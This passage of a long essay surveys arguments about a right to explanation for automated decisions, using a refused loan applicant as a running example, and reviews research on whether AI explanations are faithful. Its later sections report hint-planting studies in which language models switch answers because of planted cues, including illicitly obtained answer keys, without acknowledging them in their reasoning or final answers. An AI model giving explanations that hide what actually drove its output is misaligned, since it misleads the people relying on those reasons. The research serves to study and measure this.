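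Equal weights don't account for the cost of errors, so this score can't replace the calculation in euros. A bank would need the calculation to find out whether the explanation is financially worthwhile, and the score to find out whether it helps officers recognise mistakes.

### Results that depend on the task and the users

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different kinds of decision may need different kinds of support. In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), explanations increased reported trust only when people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Most of the evidence also comes from people less experienced than loan officers, since 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices.

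Defenders can accept all this, because the value of any tool depends on the job and on who is using it. The bank would have to test explanations on its own officers and files. This is difficult because the test requires knowing which advice was right, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To count its mistaken refusals, it would have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

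### The people the decisions are about

This standard is based on how well an explanation serves users, but an explanation that helps them may harm the people they make decisions about. Suppose now that the AI's wrong advice is to refuse applicants who would repay, and that the correct advice officers reject is to refuse applicants who would default. With the same costs as before, the explanation reduces the cost of the bank's errors from 128,000 euros to 54,000, but the number of applicants wrongly refused rises from 8 to 14.

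An evaluator using Guo, Ustun and Hullman's approach could also count the applicants' losses. The explanation would then do more harm than good if each wrongful refusal cost the applicant more than about 12,300 euros. But such a total still gives Ana no grounds for challenging her own refusal. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to users' decisions and mention a right to explanation as a separate purpose.

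The proof that a perfect decision-maker needs no explanations doesn't apply to Ana either, because it assumes the decision-maker already has the applicant's details as the model received them. Ana knows what she earns but not what the bank recorded. An explanation that included the figure of 24,000 euros would give her information she couldn't have worked out by reasoning, even if it never changed any of the officer's decisions.

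## The view that an explanation must give morally acceptable reasons

Suppose the bank tells Ana both reasons the model lowered her score, which were her recorded income and her postcode. This explanation is faithful, and it might also help loan officers make better decisions. But Ana could still object to the use of her postcode itself, because she thinks a bank has no business holding her address against her. Some philosophers therefore judge explanations by moral standards, although they mean different things by this.

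### What makes an explanation morally good

An explanation can be judged by whether the reasons it gives are legitimate grounds for the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this standard in *Justifiability and AI*, arguing that people affected by automated decisions should have a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation. A justification is an account of why a decision, or the use of a system, is acceptable. They imagine an algorithm that allocates donated organs by sensible criteria but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. This rule is easy to understand, but understanding it would make people trust the algorithm less.

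People can also judge an explanation by whether it is honest and respectful. Babic and colleagues suggest that a hospital that refuses a patient care may owe the patient a morally sensible account of the refusal. Giving one acknowledges the patient's dignity, even if it doesn't change the outcome or improve later decisions. In their view, the more an account misleads, the worse it is as a justification. They also reject giving people reasons merely to keep them quiet.

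Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who decides with the help of an AI system often needs to know the system's reasons before anybody can fairly blame her for the result.

The explanation Ana received, "The applicant's income is too low", meets only one of these standards. Income is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan. But if the bank knows about the postcode penalty and leaves it out, the explanation isn't fully honest. The officer who relies on it also can't take responsibility for penalising Ana's address, because the officer doesn't know about the penalty. If the bank said that it lends less readily to people from Ana's part of town, it would be honest and the officer would know about the penalty, but the reason might be unacceptable.

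### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is the consideration that led to a decision. A normative reason counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it led to that decision. Babic and colleagues describe a man who gives blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, since the donation service will test for it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

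The table below shows how the two kinds of reason differ in Ana's case. Only the last row assumes that she also has a large debt that the bank doesn't know about.

| Consideration | Did it lead to the refusal? | Does it count in favour of refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded income of 24,000 euros | Yes | No, because the figure is false |
| Postcode | Yes | Disputed |
| Large debt missing from the file | No | Yes |

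Baum and colleagues point out that motivating reasons can be false. Someone may eat spinach for its iron even though spinach is a poor source of iron. Similarly, the bank refused Ana partly because it used the wrong income for her. Her postcode is harder to classify, because it is correct and may help to predict who will default, but Ana can deny that this makes it a fair reason to refuse her.

Baum and colleagues use the term "motivating reasons" loosely when they apply it to software. They mean information that played a certain role in producing the output, and they don't claim that the system is aware of anything. They think that methods such as LIME could be a starting point for identifying this information. Babic and colleagues are much less hopeful. They think these methods usually fail to provide the motivating reasons they are meant to provide, so people should supply normative reasons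 instead.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers whose results fed into decisions about whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to introduce an argument with five premises:

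1. People have a right to something from decision-makers if it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with powerful institutions that they can't avoid.
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
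5. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all five hold, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy means having a say in the rules, adapting to them to reach one's own goals, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. It matters most where some people have authority over others and nobody can realistically opt out. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute goods too important to go without, so a bank would plausibly qualify. The threat is not unique to AI. Her other main example is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he has supposedly committed and so can't defend himself or obey the rules.

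The premise that explanations work better than other information is less obvious. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality tests that the applications all involved. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Behm never received an explanation, so a piece of evidence seems to have been enough to support the complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

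Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case. People need it to influence the rules and to challenge decisions. Ana's might begin:

> We refuse applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is below 0.50, because loans that people can't repay harm both them and us. We count income because it shows whether someone can afford the instalments.

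To complete this explanation, the bank would also have to defend the postcode penalty or admit that it couldn't. The other kind is a causal explanation, which combines the rules with general facts about what causes the outcome the institution wants. It helps people plan. The bank might tell Ana that people with smaller debts relative to their income are more likely to repay, and that its system gives this a lot of weight. Neither kind has to describe how the model arrived at Ana's score of 0.46. Vredenburgh's causal explanations are about what makes people repay loans, and she distinguishes them from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

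This helps Vredenburgh support the premise about cost. A simple explanation may leave out something important, a detailed one may be useless without an expert, and tailoring each one to its reader would be expensive. She would therefore require only general descriptions of the rules and give people free access to experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. She cites an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that claimants earned their yearly income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of their own calculation.

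Ana's case is harder because part of the fault lies in her file. She could read a general description of the bank's rules, agree with all of it and never find out that the bank had recorded the wrong income. The Australian claimants could see that the rule didn't fit their lives, whereas the income rule does fit Ana's. An advocate might ask for her file, but then the file, rather than the explanation, would reveal the mistake. Vredenburgh's argument works best for people who object to the rules. To help people like Ana, it also needs a duty to disclose the recorded facts.

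### Why the person who decides needs reasons

Baum and colleagues start with the decision-maker. Herbert, a human resources manager, receives a system's recommendation to exclude April, a Black woman, from the competition for a senior job. The recommendation results from a bias in the system, but Herbert has good reason to think the system has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation. April has suffered discrimination, yet it seems nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

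Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. People who can expect blame have an incentive to take care, and justice requires that April be able to hold someone to account. Otherwise her position would be like that of someone harmed by a natural disaster. They doubt that the developers or the company that bought the system can always fill the gap, because these people may have been unable to foresee this output or may have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should usually make the final decision, though they allow exceptions where the stakes are very low or where, as with some self-driving cars, there is no time to hand over control.

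Putting Herbert in charge isn't enough, however, because a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. If someone turns on a light and, by an unforeseeable accident, electrocutes a neighbour, she is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. If he learned that the system had used her race and gender, or her college, hobbies and postcode, he could at least become suspicious and check how it rated similar candidates.

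The problem is worse when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose he had placed April among his top three and the system hadn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. He could ignore the system whenever it disagreed with him, but then there would be little point in having it. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes settle the disagreement by showing whether the system or the person is more reliable, but often the records are equally good or nobody has them.

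They recommend reason explanations, which state the main considerations the system relied on, whether each counted for or against the recommendation, and how strongly. These explanations should also say when one consideration cancelled another. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as evidence against April's character, or merely as a reason to ignore her degree. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and not the other, but a counterfactual explanation wouldn't tell him which one the system used. It would say only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe.

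At Ana's bank, a reason explanation would list her recorded income of 24,000 euros and her postcode as counting against her, and her years in the job as counting in her favour. The officer could then dispute a fact, if Ana's payslip shows 34,000 euros, or the weight given to a fact, if the officer thinks the postcode shouldn't count. The explanation must be faithful for the officer to discover either disagreement, so this version of the moral view also requires faithfulness.

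Knowledge is only one condition of responsibility, though. It would be convenient, but not obviously fair, to blame an officer who can see the postcode penalty but has no authority to overrule it, or who has only two minutes for each file. Baum and colleagues don't rule out also blaming the companies involved, and in a case like this the bank would deserve most of the blame.

### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

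Babic and colleagues argue that a model can deserve trust without any explanation of how it works, as long as it is reliable and people can justify its use. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors and patients trust it because they trust the trials and the institutions that approve medicines. Similarly, an appeals judge in the United States normally reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't investigate her real motives. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be an exception, so the true reason sometimes matters.

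Babic and colleagues don't settle on one moral theory. If a patient called Tom asks why he is so far down the queue for a kidney, a justification might refer to how badly he needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he and others could expect. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race, regardless of the consequences. People can defend the allocation procedure, the resulting distribution or both. Babic and colleagues doubt that software can decide which moral principles should take priority, so they think people have to provide the justification.

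One of their own examples suggests that justifying a system requires information about how it works. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients treatment four times as often as White patients. The policy may still be acceptable if the White patients really are sicker, but it may well not be if the hospital's measure often misses illness in Black patients. Someone has to investigate the measure to find out. Similarly, the bank can't defend its postcode penalty until someone discovers that the penalty exists. This kind of investigation goes further than checking the model's overall accuracy, but it needn't explain any single decision.

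A bolder position is that justification makes information about the model's workings unnecessary. Whether the bank should lend to Ana depends on her circumstances and on what counts as a fair lending policy, not on how the model calculated 0.46. If the bank had to justify refusing someone who earns 34,000 euros and would have scored 0.51, it would fail, and Ana wouldn't need an attribution to win the argument. This reasoning is correct but incomplete, because the bank would write its justification from its own file, which contains the wrong income. The position also requires that a good reason can replace the actual reason for the decision, which becomes a serious problem when an institution has an incentive to invent good reasons.

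Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose the less drastic change of keeping technical explanations and adding justifications, which they define as accounts of the norms and values behind a system's use. They exclude texts that merely rationalise a single output. They argue that decision subjects want this information, that it helps them decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and that having to provide it makes institutions think about accountability from the start. They say a justification should be about values, present several points of view, invite disagreement and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

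Their examples concern a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sets out arguments on both sides of whether a wrong classification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system's development, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a second sheet on whether the agency follows them in practice. Without the second sheet, the agency would be describing only its intentions.

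There is still little evidence that justifications change how people respond. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project in which people affected by an algorithm for distributing donated food helped choose its priorities and became more willing to accept decisions that went against them. But they had helped design the algorithm, which few loan applicants do, so the effect may not have come from learning the reasons. Greater acceptance also isn't always good. If Ana accepted her refusal because the bank had described its values well, she would be less likely to discover the error in her file.

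### Whether an AI system has any reasons to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from explanations. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing, the applicant may reasonably ask why that factor made a difference. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may just be more common among the rich, which would be a less fair basis for lending. To tell which, the applicant needs to know the reason for using the factor. Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained. In complex systems, even identifying which factors made a difference may be impossible.

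Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would require far more openness from institutions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor argues that it is better to judge automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, however it makes its decisions.

The loose sense of "reason" that Baum and colleagues use answers only part of this objection. It allows the bank to report that borrowing history counted against the applicant, but not why it should count. The applicant has to ask the bank for that justification. Kolářová and Schmude stress that people choose what a system is for and what it should predict, and can explain these choices. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually keep their reasons secret. But companies can end this secrecy, so it hardly shows that a right to explanation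 is impossible. As for the burden of giving reasons, Vredenburgh points out that several areas of law, including US credit law, already require institutions to give them.

Patterns that nobody chose are still a difficulty. If the model learned the postcode penalty from past loans, no one at the bank had a reason for introducing it, and the bank can only give a reason for keeping it once someone has found it. Judging outcomes might well reveal the penalty, because refusals would be unusually common in some areas, but it wouldn't reveal that one applicant's income was recorded wrongly. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve every purpose people have for explanations, and correcting an individual mistake seems the hardest one to serve.

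### Whether people must already know which reasons are acceptable

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. Otherwise, learning that a bank's loan model counted an applicant's postcode doesn't help anyone decide whether to overrule it. He adds that a bank with a list of acceptable considerations can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that decisions which require an explanation, such as refusing a loan, shouldn't be left to machine learning.

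Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to select students only by their college grades and admissions test scores, and still use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. Ana's bank could do the same with income, debts and years in a job. People can also often recognise a bad reason when they see it without having a complete list of good ones. An officer who had never thought about postcodes might object as soon as she read that a postcode had lowered Ana's score.

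Robbins makes a stronger point when he argues that the requirement should apply to decisions and not to AI systems as such, because explanations are needed on account of the harm a decision can do. A film recommendation, for example, doesn't need one. His view is compatible with Vredenburgh's argument, which exempts low-stakes decisions and applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms.

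### Whether the right would make decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) challenge Vredenburgh's argument. An explanation that supports self-advocacy has to be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. Cordasco and Véliz argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They find this conflict in human decisions and a parallel to it in AI systems. Suppose an employer is hiring for a new kind of job. If she may use only criteria that she can state beforehand and prove afterwards, she may have to disregard what she learns from meeting the candidates. They conclude that demanding full explanations would systematically make such decisions worse, so an interest in self-advocacy can't justify a general right to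 them.

The objection concerns the burden the right would impose, and it is stronger for some types of decision than for others. A bank can define repayment in advance and check income and debts against documents, so lending is much less open-ended than hiring for a new job. Vredenburgh could also answer that she asks only for general descriptions of the rules, which would let institutions keep their complex models. But the more these descriptions simplify, the less reliable they become, and Ana's one-sentence explanation shows what can go wrong. Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures, and accept some loss of accuracy, when the stakes are high, the procedures distribute harms or things people are entitled to, and people have no chance to understand how to follow the rules. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe people a full explanation, but they base the duty on legality,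 fairness and trust.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, likewise accept that explanations can serve important purposes but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They disagree with Vredenburgh less than their title suggests, because she varies the duty with the stakes and admits that an explanation can't get a decision overturned without an appeals process. Their objection about poor targeting does apply to Ana, who would benefit more from a right to see and correct her file than from a general account of the bank's rules. She would still need an explanation to learn about the postcode penalty.

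### Explaining the decision instead of the model

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) suggests a way to use opaque systems and still meet the demand for reasons. He argues that people need an explanation of the final decision, which a person can give if the AI system only supports her work. He would avoid arrangements in which the system in effect decides and the person merely checks its output.

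Overreliance is one of his concerns. In an experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

Ana's bank could follow Buijsman's advice by using its system only to pick out files that need a closer look. The officer would then check the payslip, apply the bank's published criteria and give Ana her own reasons. Checking the payslip would probably have caught the wrong income, and the postcode would have had no direct effect on the decision. The postcode could still affect the decision indirectly if applicants from some areas received closer scrutiny and the officer treated a flagged file as a warning. The officer's reasons would then be acceptable and sincere, but they wouldn't explain why she had looked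 so hard for grounds to refuse.

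## Do AI systems' explanations report what drove their decisions?

Nobody can look up a large model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input, plant a cue, have another model predict the next answer, or supply a fact that the model said was missing. These tests check different things, so the explanation Ana received, "The applicant's income is too low", would pass some and fail others.

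### Attribution methods that disagree

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicts. The explanations differed in which inputs they ranked highest, in the order of those inputs, or in whether an input had raised or lowered the score. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as always trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what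 to do.

Pratama and Tseng found a similar conflict in their loan model. When averaged over many applicants, the SHAP and LIME rankings shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. SHAP ranked home ownership, LIME's top input, eleventh. A bank that reported only the top factor could therefore change the reason it gives applicants by switching explanation software, without changing the model.

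Much of this disagreement comes from choices that readers of the numbers never see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts these choices into five types, including which reference a method compares the case with. Ana's attribution compared her with the average applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, and it put income first (−0.08, against −0.05 for the postcode). Suppose the bank instead compares her with an approved applicant who scores 0.55, earns 30,000 euros, has the same job history and lives outside the penalised area. Ana's recorded income now contributes 0.005 × (24 − 30) = −0.03 and her postcode −0.06. The postcode therefore comes first, although both calculations are correct.

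Another choice is how to fill in missing details. SHAP requires predictions based on only some of Ana's details, but the model can't run on an incomplete file. The software can fill the gaps with values from applicants in general, or from applicants who resemble Ana in the details it already has. If people in penalised postcodes also tend to earn less, the two procedures give different attributions. They agree in general only when the inputs are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct, and that researchers should report the assumptions behind their numbers.

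Some of the variation, however, is noise that no assumption can justify. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model trained on census data fixed, replaced each person's exact age with a single value for their age band, and recalculated the explanations. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. In four of the six conditions, LIME's figure for age changed no more than it did between identical runs, while SHAP's changed by more than its own noise in all six. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP figure although the model still put them in the same class. A decision can therefore stay the same while its explanation changes considerably. This doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong, because the model's score can change without crossing the threshold between classes.

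Attributions also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, in which tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. This difference is not a flaw in itself, since models can reach the same predictions for different reasons, just as two banks can when they reject the same applicants.

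A language model can also introduce errors when it puts the numbers into words. Pratama and Tseng examined a case in which an applicant wanted to borrow 92,000 dollars, a full year's income, and the scoring model gave a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the language model's summary left it out. The summary also listed the applicant's age, income and business purpose as raising the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that instructions to stick to the supplied factors aren't enough. Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking that the finished text names only supplied factors, gives the right direction for each, and includes the largest one.

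### Criteria that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

A bank may be unable to choose between two conflicting methods by scoring them for faithfulness, because the scores can also conflict. In a November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria researchers use to measure faithfulness. For three of them, they prove that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Some criteria remove the inputs that an explanation names and rate it higher if the model's score falls a lot. Others keep only those inputs and rate it higher if the model's score stays high. Another group checks whether the numbers in an attribution match the changes in the model's score.

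One of their examples, a refused loan, shows how such conflicts arise. The model adds 4 points of risk when an applicant has both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but none for either alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The table gives the results of three ways of measuring each factor.

| Factor | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this | Risk points if only this remains | Share under SHAP's rule |
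|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An explanation that names heavy use of credit scores higher than one that names late payments if the test removes the named factor (4 against 3), but lower if the test keeps only that factor (0 against 3). SHAP divides the joint penalty equally, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that entry would lower the risk by more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

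Removing one factor at a time can also mislead. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues would again choose an approach based on the explanation's purpose. For refused applicants, they favour comparison with someone close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know where the application fell short. In Ana's case, this comparison could rank the postcode first.

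This makes the label "faithful" less informative than it seems. A bank that says its explanations scored well should also name the criterion it used, because it could have tried several and reported only the best score.

### Planting a hint

Self-explanations need other tests, because they usually contain no numbers to compare. In the best-known one, researchers plant a cue and check whether the model acknowledges using it:

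1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

This test is useful because the researchers know one likely influence on the answer, having put it there themselves. Ana's explanation would fail an equivalent test because it doesn't mention her postcode, which made the difference between a loan and a refusal.

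The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that planted cues could sway language models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that when hints influenced its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model acknowledged them only 25% of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In March 2026, Young's *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer and Young could judge its reasoning from the text, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the results, since two models of 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

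These figures depend heavily on how someone judges what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed gave 82.6%. A single stricter judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. (The paper's own breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82% for the phrase search, so the 74.4% is the least secure of the three.) The gap between the last two methods varies greatly with the kind of hint:

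| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods differ mainly because mentioning a hint isn't the same as giving it as a reason. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours B, says it will work the problem out independently, and then reasons its way to B. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer may not. For hints about an expert's opinion, the search and panel accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 2 that they rejected.

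Rankings change as well. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models with the search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% with the first method and 74.8% with the second, while Anthropic reported 39%. Part of the gap from Anthropic's figure may come from Young's more explicit hints or a newer version of the model. Buyers who want the model with the most faithful explanations therefore can't simply compare percentages from different studies.

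Which text people read also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a bank used such a model and passed on only the final answer, an applicant could miss an influence recorded in the reasoning.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

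In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A short text can't record everything that influenced a model, and leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of it false. With three small models, they first reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80% of explanations failed the hint test. They then put the failed explanations through other tests. In one, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots, and an explanation passed if this changed the model's answer. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% did in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

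Tests show that written reasoning often affects the answer even when it leaves something out. But reasoning that passes these tests doesn't necessarily report the right influences. Measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning can also be misleading. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of them more faithful by an external criterion. Removing the written reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less, so this measure wrongly ranked it as the less faithful of the two.

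Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for many explanations of each answer, reasoning that one might mention what another omits. With sixteen attempts, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual marks. Even the 90% is less reassuring for someone like Ana, who received only one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

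The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it helps Ana very little because the explanation omits the factor she would most like to dispute.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues criticise hint tests on different grounds. These tests work only when a hint fools the model, and they expect this to happen less often as models improve. Their own test, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case:

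1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the answer. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
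4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

> NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right in 70% of cases without explanations and in 79% with them. The explanations added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. NSG would be 1 if explanations made every prediction correct, 0 if they made no difference, and negative if they made predictions worse.

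Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five models, several of them among the 18, served as predictors. Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5% and a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average NSG across models ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about car accidents to 42.8% for predicting diabetes. On particular datasets, some models' explanations had no detectable benefit or made predictions worse.

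To check whether a model's own explanation helps more than any sensible account of its answer would, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, depending on the model family. This advantage held even when the other model was stronger, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide.

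Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from outsiders, so outsiders' explanations produced almost nine-tenths of the gain. Their share was even higher in the other families. With a starting accuracy of 70%, the GPT-5 family's advantage is worth about 1.3 extra correct predictions in every 100. Most of what the test measures is therefore information that a well-informed outsider could supply from the case and the answer. That may be enough for an officer who wants to predict what the system will do, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanations report an inner process.

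Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if every predictor that reads it gets a similar case wrong. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with small models at the upper end and leading ones at around 7%. In one moral dilemma, a model cited a principle, but its decision no longer followed that principle when the sexes of the pedestrians were swapped. On the income data, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when race or sex did. The researchers see this mainly as difficulty in describing relevant considerations, not as an attempt to hide bias.

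NSG falls short of 100% partly because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always picked Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual figure was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

On this test, Ana's explanation would help someone predict the decision for an applicant with her postcode and a much higher income, but it would mislead them about an applicant with her income and a postcode that carries no penalty.

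### Supplying the missing fact

When a model rejects an option, its explanation often cites missing information, which researchers can then add before asking again. Rastogi (September 2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with questions about people and films. One question was which of two films had a director who died later, and the model chose from six options with short profiles. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model then chose that film and cited the new sentence. The date was false, but this didn't matter because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

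A switch like this doesn't prove much by itself, because any change to a profile might draw the model's attention to it. Rastogi therefore added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, to the same profile, and the model kept its original choice. Rastogi also added both sentences to an option the model had never mentioned, and asked the unchanged question again to check that the answer was stable.

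The overall results were mixed:

- **Three models, four options:** in 25 cases only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the edited option, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant one did. This difference survived a correction for the twelve comparisons in the study.
- **Three other models, four options:** the figures were 10 and 6, too close to show an effect.
- **The original three models, six options:** the figures were 32 and 15, which didn't survive the correction.

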